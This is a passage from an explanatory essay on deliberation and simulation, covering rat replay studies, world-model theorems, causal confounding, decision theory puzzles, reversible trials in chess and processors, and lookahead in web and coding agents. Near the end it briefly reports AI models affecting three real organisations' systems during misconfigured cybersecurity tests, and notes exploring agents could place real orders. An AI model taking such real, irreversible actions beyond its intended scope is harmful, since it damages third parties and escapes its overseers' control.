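Head turns don't guarantee good choices either. Breton, Seeland and Redish (2015), in *Aging impairs deliberation and behavioral flexibility in inter-temporal choice*, let rats choose between a side that gave one food pellet after a second and a side that usually gave more pellets after a longer wait. Each visit to the slower side lengthened its wait by a second, and each visit to the other side shortened it by a second, so a rat could do better by keeping track of how its choices changed the wait. Rats more than 27 months old showed more VTE than younger ones, and for longer, but their VTE was no longer tied to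 flexible changes in their choices.

### Replay and the coming choice

Sweeps occur while a rat moves or looks around. When it pauses or sleeps, its place cells also fire in rapid sequences that retrace paths through the maze, usually during short bursts of fast electrical activity. Researchers call this replay. It might help the rat consider options before a choice, or it might help maintain memories, more like the robot's night-time reruns.

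Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, designed a task to separate the two. Four rats worked in a maze with eight arms, only one of which gave a large reward at any time. On each trial, a rat started at a home port, then held its nose in one of two central ports for 2 to 20 seconds before picking an arm. The good arm stayed the same until the rat had earned between 4 and 15 rewards there, then changed without warning, so the rat had to search again. The waits gave the rats plenty of time to plan just before choosing, and with eight arms, a replayed arm could easily differ from the one chosen.

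Between about 35% and 47% of the bursts, depending on the rat, represented a part of the maze other than the one the rat was in. Gillespie and colleagues found that replaying an arm made the rat neither more nor less likely to visit it. If the bursts had been part of planning, replay should have made a visit more likely, or perhaps less likely if the arm looked bad. The rats tended to replay arms that had given rewards in the past, even after the rewards stopped, and arms they had not visited recently. This would be expected if replay preserves memories that would otherwise fade.

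The study is strong evidence against the idea that rats generally use replay to choose their next move. It doesn't refute the claim about sweeps, which are a different kind of activity and occur at different moments. The rats were well trained, and VTE fades with practice, so they may have had little left to deliberate about. But they had something to work out in each search phase, and replay didn't guide their next choice there either.

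*Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* describes a similar pattern in an experiment with electric shocks. The rats' replay occurred overwhelmingly at the main reward site between trials, with very little at the point of choice. Among the few exceptions, one rat replayed a path up an arm where it would get a shock, then a path up the safe arm, and later did the same again. This could be deliberation, but these were forced-choice trials, and two pairs of events from one animal are too few to support a conclusion.

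Other work links hippocampal activity more closely to choice. Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats*, could predict where a rat would go from cells that fired in the five seconds before it entered an arena. That activity may reflect a decision already made rather than the comparison that led to it. In humans, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found more replay of possible paths before a choice when planning was more useful. After feedback, when no action was coming up, replay favoured paths that people had visited less. Replay may therefore support planning at some moments and preserve memories at others, which is roughly what Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018) concluded in their review, *The Role of Hippocampal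 Replay in Memory and Planning*.

Gillespie and colleagues mention reports of rats replaying shortcuts they had never taken and places they could see but not reach. These sequences can't be plain recordings of experience, but that doesn't settle what they are for. Diekmann, Cheng and Piray (2023), in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, propose a mechanism that helps an animal learn and can also construct sequences it never experienced. An animal could therefore generate new paths to improve its habits without using them to make its current choice.

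These studies give fairly good evidence that rats simulate options and much weaker evidence that they deliberate. The sweeps represent particular paths ahead of the animal while its body does something else, but none of the studies changed a sweep to see whether the rat's choice changed too. A better test would disrupt only the sweeps down the left arm, without affecting the rat's movement or memory, and check whether it chose differently.

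### Must a capable agent have a world model?

With the rats, researchers can see something like a simulation but can't tell whether the choice depends on it. For artificial agents, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reason from successful choices to a world model. In *General agents contain world models*, they prove that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals with several steps must have one. Such an agent can't work the way the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991, when he argued that the world is its own best model and that an intelligent machine could keep looking at it instead of using an internal copy.

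The theorem is about an agent that receives a goal and then acts. Its world has finitely many states and at least two actions, the agent sees the state in full, and the probabilities of what follows each action never change. The agent must also be able to get from every state to every other. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, such as "reach the door, then the box, then the red target", or a pair of alternative sequences, either of which is enough. The agent has a failure rate *δ*, which means that its chance of achieving any such goal is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance.

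Under these assumptions, the agent's policy determines an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For *n* greater than 1, the estimate is off by at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ]

Suppose a push east moves a box with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips. If a perfect agent can handle goals with 51 subgoals, the estimate of this probability is within 0.08 of the truth. With 201 subgoals, it is within 0.04. Longer goals can offset a much lower success rate, since an agent that handles 201 subgoals but succeeds only a quarter as often as the best possible agent (*δ* = 0.75) still gives an estimate within 0.08.

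The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which alternative it chooses. In a simplified version, an experimenter might tell the robot that it can succeed either by stepping left and then having at most 30 of its next 50 pushes work, or by stepping right and then having more than 30 work. A competent robot steps right, since on average 40 will work. The experimenter raises the number from 30 and notes where the robot switches to the left. If this happens at about 40, the experimenter can infer that each push has about a 40/50, or 0.8, probability of working, without seeing any pushes. Repeating this for other actions and states builds a model of the whole environment.

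Richens and colleagues also show that the argument fails for agents that care only about the next state. The behavior of even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing useful about the probabilities. Their result also allows for gaps in the models of more capable agents. If a push breaks the box one time in a hundred, the possible error even for a perfect agent with 201 subgoals is about 0.01, as large as the probability itself. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned about this danger.

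The assumptions also exclude some of the cases where looking ahead matters most. If a box can jam permanently, the robot can't get from the jammed state back to the others, so the theorem doesn't apply. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses partial observability and randomness.

Even if we accept the theorem, it doesn't follow that the agent simulates anything. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities, and they show that anyone who has the agent's policy can work one out. In their proof, the experimenter's algorithm builds the model from the agent's responses to many different goals. When the agent acts, it has to produce only one action for one goal. It may do this by running a model forward, but the proof holds even if it doesn't.

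A planning program could store its best action for each goal and each history of states and actions in a lookup table, like the ones for chess endings, and a second agent could just look them up. The second agent would perform as well as the planner, so the theorem would apply to it equally, and the experimenter would extract the same model from both, although only the planner ever simulated anything. Richens and colleagues present their result's independence from the agent's training and architecture as a strength, and for many purposes it is. But it also means that we can't use the result to distinguish an agent that simulates from one that doesn't.

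The theorem's proof requires the agent to do well on only *n* suitably chosen goals, and a table could easily hold the answers to those. A table covering every possible goal would be far larger. With only ten states and four actions, there are 40 state-action pairs, and so 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) different sets of pairs that could serve as a goal, even before goals are combined into sequences. One could reasonably argue that no real agent could hold such a table, that a network of realistic size has to compress it somehow, and that running a compact model when needed may well be the most efficient way. That argument is about efficiency, however, and goes beyond the theorem.

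The two kinds of agent would behave differently if the environment changed, as when the engineers put up a wall in the box robot's way. The theorem can't reveal this difference because it assumes that the environment stays the same. It does allow the goals to change, but an agent can cope with that without simulating when it chooses, as with devaluation tests. To find out whether a network runs its model before it acts, researchers have to examine its internal computations, as some have done by decoding plans inside networks that play games.

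## What would happen if an option were taken

The second of the four conditions requires simulations to be counterfactually sound, meaning they must predict what would happen if the system took the option. This can differ greatly from what usually accompanies the option in the records a world model learns from.

### The icy bridge

Suppose that a company trains a driverless van on the records of its human drivers. The drivers can see whether a certain bridge is icy. They cross it only on clear days and take a longer road otherwise, so the records show that 100% of crossings were safe. Half of all days are icy, and a crossing on ice is safe only 20% of the time. The van can't see ice. If it crosses every day, the share of its crossings that are safe is

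0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

Both figures are correct, but they are different probabilities. The 100% is the probability that a crossing is safe given that we observe one, written P(safe | cross). The 60% is the probability that a crossing is safe if something makes the van cross whatever the state of the road, written P(safe | do(cross)). The "do" marks an intervention, which sets the action independently of its usual causes. To get each figure, we average the probabilities of a safe crossing on clear and icy days. For the 100%, we weight them by the shares of clear and icy days among the days when drivers crossed, which are 1 and 0. For the 60%, we use the shares among all days.

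Ice is a confounder here, since it affects both whether drivers cross and whether crossing is safe. If the van sees a human driver cross, it has good evidence that the road is clear. Its own decision to cross is no evidence, because it would have crossed anyway. But the result of crossing is evidence, and one safe crossing raises the probability that the road is clear that day from 50% to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%.

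The mistake can change the decision. Suppose arriving by the bridge is worth 1, a crash is worth 0, and arriving late by the long road is worth 0.8. A van that uses the records values the bridge at 1 and crosses, although the bridge is really worth 0.6 to it. With an ice sensor, it could do as the drivers do and average 0.9. The two probabilities would also agree, because once the van knows the state of the road, its choice to cross can't seem to reveal anything more about the road.

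More records of the same kind wouldn't help. Even if one driver in ten crossed on icy days regardless, about 93% of recorded crossings would be safe. If those records also noted the ice, an engineer could work out the 20% from them and weight it by the number of icy days. But the original records contain no icy crossings, so the 20% has to come from somewhere else, such as a test on a closed road. A world model trained only on them could simulate thousands of crossings and never produce a skid. (MuZero, a program that learns its own model of a game, also makes errors about plans it hasn't tried.)

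### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A sequence model is a network trained to predict the next item in a series. Engineers can turn one into an agent by having it carry out the actions it predicts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how this can go wrong. In its smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box.

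The model predicts the expert's results well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of ½, and once the expert has picked a box, it correctly predicts a prize. When the model itself has to pick, with no information about where the prize is, it picks a box at random, say box 1, and adds this choice to the series. In its training data, a choice of box 1 always meant that the prize was in box 1, so it predicts a prize with certainty. It would have predicted the same if it had picked box 2. In the notation above, it uses P(prize | box 1) = 1 when it should use P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

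Statistics alone can't show which figure is right. If somebody put the prize into whichever box the player picked, the records could look the same, but picking a box would guarantee the prize. The model must represent whether the prize's position caused the choice or the choice caused the prize's position.

The delusion can also persist despite evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues simulated a player with five levers, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert it imitates pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the player first pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds that lever 3 is best, relative to any other lever, by six, while the missing reward divides them by only three. The player's probability that lever 3 is best therefore rises from 1/5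 to 1/3. If it treats the pull as an intervention, only the missing reward counts, and the probability falls to 1/13.

In three runs of 20 pulls each, the player treated its pulls as evidence, and in two of them it settled on a wrong lever. In one of those two, it pulled the same wrong lever 19 times and won only five rewards. In three other runs, it treated its pulls as interventions, tried more levers early on, and ended up mostly on the best one. Six runs are only an illustration, but the difference follows from the arithmetic.

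Language models can make the same error because their own words and the user's go into the same sequence of tokens. If a restaurant's chatbot guesses that there are cheeseburgers on the menu, the guess becomes part of the text it continues from, and it may treat it as information about the menu. The error should be small if the user's text already contains the menu, because the model then has little left to infer from its guess.

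Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy in which the model takes its own action during training, and the expert then shows what he would have done at that point. Training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability. This requires an expert on hand, because recorded demonstrations generally aren't enough. Once the model departs from the recorded action, the record no longer shows what would have come next. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem. Their argument explains how the error arises, but not how common it is in current language models, many of which have had further training on their own outputs.

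### Several reachable options and one choice

A planning program also has to consider actions that it won't take. It typically starts from the present state, applies each available action in the world model, and marks the resulting states as reachable. It then does the same from each of those states until it finds the goal or runs out of time. A state is reachable if carrying out some sequence of actions would lead to it. If the van can take either the bridge or the long road from the depot, the program marks both as reachable, although the van will drive only one.

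This holds even if the program is deterministic, always returning the same route from the same information. It returns the long road because it compared the routes and found that one better, and it can't compare them without working out where the bridge leads. Someone with a copy of the program and a faster computer could know the answer first, but that wouldn't make the bridge any less reachable. The same is true of the cliff in Drescher's example.

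The word "could" has two meanings here. "The van could get a flat tyre" means that there is some chance it will. "The van could turn left" means that it would turn left if its program selected that, which can be true even if there is no chance that the program will select it.

The objection that "reachable" is just another word for "possible" is partly right, because the definition relies on a claim about what would happen if the program acted. The program gets that claim from its world model, so its marks are only as accurate as the model. With a model trained on the drivers' records, the program would mark the far side of the bridge as safely reachable even on an icy day.

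### Can someone deliberating predict her own choice?

Some philosophers argue that a person can't rationally deliberate about a choice while assigning probabilities to what she will choose. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) lists Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi among those who accept this claim, and Joyce and Hájek among those who reject it. If the claim is true, a program that keeps statistics on its own choices would have to ignore those statistics to deliberate rationally.

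In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) bases his argument on betting. Hájek's example of a diner choosing between red and white wine makes the argument easier to follow. Suppose she prefers red.

1. Someone offers her a bet that pays $1 if she orders red. She now has four options, since she can order either wine with or without the bet.
2. She controls what she orders, so red with the bet beats the other three options at any price below $1. Her fair price for the bet is therefore $1.
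3. Her probability for an event is her fair price for a $1 bet on it. So she is certain that she will order red.
4. While she is deliberating, an option is available to her only if it is compatible with everything she is certain of. White is therefore not available.
5. The only option left is the one that her principles of choice permit, so these principles have nothing to rule out.
6. Principles of choice must rule something out at least some of the time. So while she is deliberating, she should not assign probabilities to her options.

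Levi considers such probabilities useless because the diner couldn't use them to work out the value of anything. He doesn't claim that they are contradictory, and the diner could have them. He also says the argument depends on equating probabilities with betting rates, as step 3 does.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects that step because a bet can interfere with the event it is about. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it. He also rejects step 4, since the diner can still order white even if she is certain that she won't. If she is certain only that she will choose rationally, she may still need time to work out which wine that means, and she wouldn't be deliberating if she saw the answer at once.

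Hájek thinks people clearly do have such probabilities. The diner would surely judge herself more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol. Someone weighing two job offers may also think herself more likely to accept one after it goes up by $10,000, even though she hasn't decided.

Spohn argues more simply that, to decide, a person needs to know what each act would lead to and how much she would like the result. The probability that she will perform the act is part of neither, so it has no role in the decision. Hájek replies that some decision theories do use these probabilities, and that people could have them even if no theory did.

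Spohn seems to be right about the kind of simulation a planner needs. The bridge is 60% safe for the van whether the van crosses every day or once a year, so the calculation never uses the probability that it will cross. The program can still have such a probability. It can record that it takes the long road on 95% of days and simulate the bridge correctly, as long as it doesn't use that record as evidence about the ice. In a reply to Hájek, Vavova describes the disputed claim as one about taking evidence of one's likely choice into account. That version is closer to what matters for a machine, because the harm comes from how the machine uses the prediction.

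### Deliberation that changes the agent's own probabilities

The philosopher Brian Skyrms treats predicting one's choice as part of deliberating. In his models, an agent starts with a probability for each of its acts and revises those probabilities as it thinks. An act becomes more probable as long as its expected value exceeds the alternative's. Huttegger (2023) applies this idea to Newcomb's problem in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*.

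In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or take both. A good predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Suppose the million is there with probability 0.9 given that the agent takes one box and 0.1 given that it takes both. Then taking one box has an expected value of $900,000, and taking both has an expected value of $101,000. Evidential decision theory calculates the values this way because it treats the act as evidence about what is in the box. Causal decision theory replaces P(million | one box) with P(million | do(one box)). The choice can't change what is already in the box, so this probability is the same for both acts, and taking both is always worth $1,000 more.

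Some evidential theorists argue that the two theories agree after enough reflection. The predictor presumably relied on something that also shapes the agent's beliefs and desires. Once the agent knows those beliefs and desires, its choice should provide little further evidence about the box, and the gap between 0.9 and 0.1 should shrink. Skyrms found that deliberation could stop before the gap closed. With these payoffs, the two acts have equal value when the gap is 0.001, because a 0.001 difference in the chance of a million is worth $1,000. At that point, neither act gains probability, and the agent may stay almost settled on one box.

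In Huttegger's model, the agent keeps learning about its own attitudes as long as its act provides any evidence about the box, even when the two values are tied. The gap then falls below 0.001, taking both boxes becomes the better act, and the probability of taking both rises towards 1. The agent may lean towards taking one box at first and later switch to taking both, without observing anything new.

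Much depends on the assumption that the gap keeps shrinking. Huttegger defends this assumption for agents whose choices depend only on their beliefs, their desires and the decision rule they endorse, which he calls acting with integrity. The gap may remain if an agent thinks the predictor knows something about it that reflection can't reveal. A program could well be in that position if its developers had watched it face the same choice thousands of times.

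### The five-and-ten problem

Self-knowledge can also lead an agent to take the obviously worse option. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate this with an agent that can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own program and its universe's program, and the universe pays out whatever amount the agent picks.

The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take 5, I get *x*, and if I take 10, I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Given enough time to search, it always takes the 5, although one would expect it to take the 10.

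The trouble comes from the statement *S*, "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0". In ordinary logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. For example, "if Paris is in Spain, then 2 + 2 = 5" is true because Paris is not in Spain.

1. Suppose that there is a proof of *S*. The agent will find it, see that 5 is larger than 0, and take the 5.
2. The first half of *S* is then true, because the agent takes 5 and gets 5.
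3. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take 10.
4. So if there is a proof of *S*, then *S* is true. The agent can work this out from its own program.
5. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, if the agent can prove that a proof of *S* would make *S* true, it can prove *S* itself.
6. The agent therefore finds a proof of *S* and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The logic contains no mistake, and more thinking doesn't help. The agent has proved a true "if … then" statement, but it doesn't describe what would happen if the agent took the $10. Since the agent never takes the $10, it never sees the outcome that would show this.

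The result depends partly on the agent's design, because this agent takes the 5 only if it finds a suitable proof and otherwise takes the 10. An agent that searches proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first it finds of either kind takes the 10 in this universe. But if the universe produces the same payments in a more complicated way, the spurious proof can be the shortest.

Using probabilities leads to a similar difficulty. If the agent is certain that it won't take the 10, then P(result | take 10) is 0 divided by 0. Giving the 10 a tiny probability makes the division possible, but the answer can still be wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly because a damaged agent does many things badly, so it keeps going left. This is the same mistake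 as with the bridge, since going right would be a sign of damage but wouldn't cause it.

A better remedy is to have the agent occasionally take each action at random, without being able to predict when. It then learns what follows from taking the 10, much as the van would learn about ice by crossing whatever the weather. But this shows only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. A rare random theft might go unpunished and pay well, but the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent that steals routinely.

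Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real machines to struggle with a choice between banknotes, and people take the $10 without difficulty. The example matters because nobody has a general account of how an agent should reason about actions that it knows it won't take. Someone looking from outside can replace the agent's output with 10 and run the universe's program, which gives $10, but this requires a boundary between the agent and the rest of the universe. The van's engineers created that boundary by building a world model that takes actions as inputs.

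The boundary is much harder to place if the universe contains a copy of the agent. Suppose two robots run the same program and face the same choice. If one robot simulates changing only its own action, it simulates a situation that can't arise. If it simulates changing both actions, it treats its decision as controlling a machine it has no way of affecting.

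## Reversibility of a trial

A trial can change three things that it should leave alone: the outside world, the state from which the agent tries its next option, and the agent's freedom to reject the option it has just tried. Often it changes all three. A robot that jams a real box has changed the room, spoiled the starting point for its next attempt, and lost the chance to push the box another way. But a trial can also change any one of these without changing the others.

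A car maker choosing between two bumpers may crash one car with each. Neither crash can be undone, but the second test still starts with an undamaged car of the same model, and the engineers can still reject either bumper.

In some trials, only the starting state is wrong. Suppose the van's planning program simulates taking the bridge, then doesn't refill the simulated fuel tank before simulating the long road. The long road now seems to leave the van stranded, but the real van hasn't moved, and the program can still reject the bridge.

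Suppose instead that the program simulates each route on a fresh copy of its map, but a bug marks the bridge as the chosen route as soon as the program has simulated it, whatever the result. The world and the map are unchanged, and the program could still simulate the long road correctly, but doing so would no longer affect the choice. The closest human case is the imagined object that "overrides all competitors", as Dewey puts it in *Human Nature and Conduct*. That case is a less clear example, because a person with a strong craving has changed in other ways too.

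A useful trial always changes something, because the agent has to keep the result. If a planner simulated a trip across a bridge and then erased its memory of the result, it could repeat the simulation forever and learn nothing. A trial also uses time and computation. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of agents that users can interrupt and redirect, treats these as already spent and leaves them out of the state that a program has to restore, which is reasonable unless there is a deadline.

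### Making and unmaking a chess move

Many chess programs use a single internal board for the whole search. To try a move, the program makes it on this board, examines the replies, and then unmakes it. Before making the move, the program has to record any information it will need to restore the earlier position. If a bishop captures a knight, for example, the new position doesn't show which piece was captured, so the program has to record it. It also has to record which players may still castle, because moving a king ends that right.

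In a real game of chess, a player can move her king out and then back to its original square. The pieces may then be where they were before, but she can no longer castle, so moving the king back does not fully undo the first move. The program can undo a king move because it restores the whole record, including the right to castle.

If a chess program doesn't restore the right to castle when it undoes a trial move, it will evaluate every later option as though castling were impossible, even though the real board hasn't changed. Programmers look for such errors by having the program count all legal sequences of moves. The normal starting position allows exactly 197,281 sequences of four moves, two by each player, so any other total means that the program has an error in its rules or in how it undoes moves. Other programs avoid the problem by copying the board for each trial and discarding the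 copy.

Even a chess search that correctly restores the position has lasting effects. The program usually stores its evaluations of positions in case it reaches them again by another route, which speeds up later trials and occasionally changes their results. The search also uses time on the tournament clock, so a program that examines every option thoroughly may lose on time.

### Processors that run ahead

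A processor also does work that it may have to undo, through a technique called speculative execution. Which instruction comes next often depends on a value that has not yet arrived from memory. Instead of waiting, the processor guesses which way the program will go, usually from what happened before, and runs the instructions on that path. It keeps the results if the guess was right; otherwise it discards them and takes the other path.

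In January 2018, security researchers disclosed a group of processor weaknesses called Spectre. Instructions that the processor later discards can load data into its cache, a small and fast memory, and the data stay there afterward. Reading from the cache takes less time than reading from main memory, so another program may be able to use timing differences to infer information it shouldn't have. The processor had restored everything its designers promised to restore, but that promise didn't cover the contents of the cache. Any claim that a trial is reversible depends on a list of what will be restored, and there may be ways to observe changes to things that aren't on the list.

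Speculative execution would not be deliberation even if the processor cleaned its cache perfectly. The processor keeps the results when it guessed the path correctly, however good or bad they are. Suppose the instructions on the guessed path set the balance of a bank account to zero. If the program's condition selects that path, the processor keeps the zero without comparing this outcome with the one on the other path. Even if it ran both paths at the same time, the condition alone would decide which to discard. The trial is reversible, but whether the processor keeps the results does not depend on how desirable they are, so the fourth condition fails. Arguably there is no simulation either, since the processor provisionally carries out the real instructions instead of predicting what they would do.

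### Rehearsing an insult

Suppose a woman's colleague has taken credit for her work, and she imagines insulting him in front of the whole office. This changes nothing in the office, but it may make her angrier. If she then imagines having a quiet word with him, it may seem feeble, though it might have seemed sensible if she had imagined it first. The first rehearsal has changed her state of mind when she considers the next option. If she gets angry enough, she may also become unable to reject the insult.

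Dewey recognized this problem, and reports William James's view that passion keeps the imagination on thoughts that feed it, until there is no room for others. Dewey adds that Oliver Cromwell would work himself into a rage when he wanted to do something he thought was wrong. If so, Cromwell was using rehearsal to remove the option of holding back.

We can't solve the problem by requiring that imagined acts leave a person's feelings alone. On Dewey's account, feelings about what she imagines are how she compares her options. If she feels ashamed when she pictures her colleague's face, her shame is a result of the trial and she should keep it. The trouble starts when a feeling about one option affects how she judges another. Changing the order gives a rough test. If the quiet word does better when she imagines it first, her anger from the other rehearsal has probably carried over. The test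 is only rough because order can matter for good reasons, such as when the first rehearsal reminds her of a fact that bears on both options. (The test also suits language models, which can't unwrite the text of one trial before they begin the next.)

Dewey's remedy was to add feelings rather than remove them. Sympathy, for instance, can check hatred by bringing to mind what hatred would keep out.

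### Two ways for a web agent to look ahead

Some software agents are language models that operate a web browser by reading the current page and outputting an action, such as clicking a link or typing into a box. In 2024, two research groups gave these agents opposite ways of looking ahead. Both groups used GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, so their success rates are mainly of historical interest.

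*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that tries actions on the actual website and then goes back. From each page, the agent proposes up to five actions and carries them out. A language model scores each resulting page 1 for success, 0.5 for a page on the way to success and 0 for failure, and the program averages 20 such scores. The program continues from the most promising page and examines up to 20 pages before settling on a sequence of actions. To return to an earlier page, it resets the whole website and repeats the actions that led there, because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text already typed.

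On VisualWebArena, which has 910 tasks on working copies of three websites, this search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4%. In a test on 200 tasks, the agent succeeded 24.5% of the time without search and 37.0% with it. Success rose to 43.5% when a perfect judge of success replaced the language model in that role, so some of the remaining failures came from poor judgement of the pages.

The agent performs its actions, so it isn't simulating anything under the definition used here. Its trials are reversible only because the researchers own the websites and can reset them. On a real shopping site, the same agent might place an order while trying out its options. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest blocking such actions or training a world model for the search to use.

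*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called WebDreamer that takes the second approach. WebDreamer prompts a language model to describe how the page would change after each candidate action. The model then scores the predicted results on the same scale of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the agent performs the action with the highest average. Looking one step ahead worked best. The comparison below covers all three methods. The success rates for VisualWebArena come from a subset of 233 tasks, and the steps and times come from its shopping site.

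| | No lookahead | Acting and going back | Predicting the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on VisualWebArena | 17.6% | 26.2% | 23.6% |
| Steps per shopping task | 4.5 | 11.4 | 4.5 |
| Seconds per shopping task | 87.7 | 785.7 | 179.4 |
| Success on 100 tasks on live websites | 26.0% | Not feasible | 37.0% |

Trying actions and then undoing them solved about six more of the 233 tasks than predicting their outcomes did, but took over four times as long. Gu and colleagues couldn't use this method on live websites such as Amazon, because nobody outside the company can reset the site.

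Predicting an action's effects instead of taking the action makes the trial reversible on any site, however accurate the world model is, but the agent's success depends on that accuracy. When a small model not trained for this task made the predictions instead of GPT-4o, the success rate on VisualWebArena fell to 17.2%, slightly below that of the agent with no lookahead. Training the small model on 3.1 million examples of web actions and their effects raised the rate to 21.9%.

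### Points of no return

Both systems from 2024 treated going back as something a website either allows or doesn't. In *WebOperator*, Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) made it depend on the action. Scrolling or opening a menu changes only temporary state. They call submitting a form or deleting an item destructive because it changes persistent state, such as the data on the site's server.

Their program uses simple rules to predict whether an action is destructive. It flags most buttons and the Enter key, for example, but not ordinary links. After the agent acts, the program checks whether the browser sent the server a request to change data or only to fetch a page. If data may have changed, the program discards its search tree and starts a new one from the current page. This keeps the agent from planning a return to a state that no longer exists, but the check happens too late to prevent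 the change.

To return to an earlier state, WebOperator opens a second browser tab and retraces its steps there, comparing each page with a stored copy. If a page differs, it closes the new tab and abandons the attempt. The original tab is unaffected, but both tabs use the same server, so the site's data are safe only if WebOperator has recognised every destructive action.

With GPT-4o, WebOperator solved 54.6% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, another collection of copied websites. Koh and colleagues had reached 19.2% there with an earlier version of the model. Better ways of going back can't explain most of that difference. Dihan and colleagues tested the parts on 155 tasks, adding them one at a time. The agent solved 85 tasks when it proposed several actions but had no tree search. With ordinary tree search it solved 80, and that didn't change when the program could also detect destructive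 actions and return to pages more quickly. Adding a rule that delayed risky actions until they seemed worthwhile raised the total to 91, and retracing steps in a second tab raised it to 93. Differences of two or five tasks could easily be chance, but the test provides no evidence that being able to go back helps much without good judgement about when to take a step that can't be undone.

That judgement was crude, since only about 37% of the actions the program flagged in advance turned out to be destructive. Dihan and colleagues mention learned world models as a possible improvement, though these would take more computation.

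### Simulating pages and tools

Several groups have followed WebDreamer in building world models for web agents. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) describes WebEvolver, in which the world model and the agent develop together, and R-WoM, which looks up information to correct outdated or invented predictions. The approach has also spread beyond web pages. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), a planner tries out software tool calls in a world model and revises its plan before making any real call. *Seer* (2026), a system for research agents, predicts what a particular tool call would return without modeling the rest of the environment.

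It is less clear how much agents gain from simulating actions before taking them. *WebWorld* (2026) tested a world model by letting an agent simulate several candidate actions at each step. More elaborate search did only slightly better, and the paper concludes that world models are more valuable for producing training data. *DynaWeb* (2026) trains its agent partly on website visits simulated by a world model. An agent trained this way may do well without simulating anything when it acts, like the Dreamer policies that Murphy describes.

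In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), the agent decides at each step whether to simulate an action or perform it. A simulation leaves the environment unchanged but adds the predicted result to the same record as the real ones. If the agent later mistakes a prediction for a real result, the trial has changed the state it started from.

It can also be unclear whether an agent is still free to reject an option. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) uses a separate language model to forecast where an agent's next action will lead, through to the end of the task. The forecasting model's instructions describe the action as already chosen but not yet performed. The forecast can serve as a trial only if the agent can still reject the action.

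### Files that branch

Reversible trials are much easier when the options concern files, because a computer can copy files exactly. If a programming agent has three ideas for fixing a bug, *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives each idea its own branch, which behaves like a complete copy of the project. To save work, the system copies a file only when a branch changes it. The original files stay frozen while any branch exists, so all three fixes start from the same state and none can affect another. For the files, each branch is an almost perfect world model, since the agent can run the real tests on a fix without changing the original.

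Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the project had 100 files or 10,000. Discarding a branch with a megabyte of changes took 0.89 milliseconds, and adopting it took 2.1. *DeltaBox* (2026) also saves the state of running programs. It does this while the agent waits for its language model's output, so it adds little delay. At these speeds, computing time is hardly a reason to avoid trials.

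By default, Wang and Zheng's system keeps the first branch that succeeds and invalidates the others. This makes sense if any fix that passes the tests will do. If some fixes are better than others, the rule can end the comparison before the best one has finished, so the system also has a mode that runs all the branches and keeps the one with the highest score.

Their prototype restores only files, so discarding a branch doesn't recall an email the agent sent from it. Whether a trial is reversible depends on where its effects occur. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models affected the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests that the models had been told were simulations.

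The agent must also decide what to remember after going back. Suppose it finds a key in a drawer, takes it, gets stuck, and returns to a state before it took the key. The key is then back in the drawer, so a memory of having it would be false. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) restores both the environment and the agent's record of the failed attempt to an earlier point. It keeps a separate memory of facts about the environment, past milestones and the reasons for the failure, and deliberately leaves out the agent's current state. Across three sets of long tasks, this raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over the methods it was compared with. The memory also has to record the conditions under which an attempt failed, because an agent that concludes too much from one failure may rule out options that would have worked.

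### Holding back effects and making up for them

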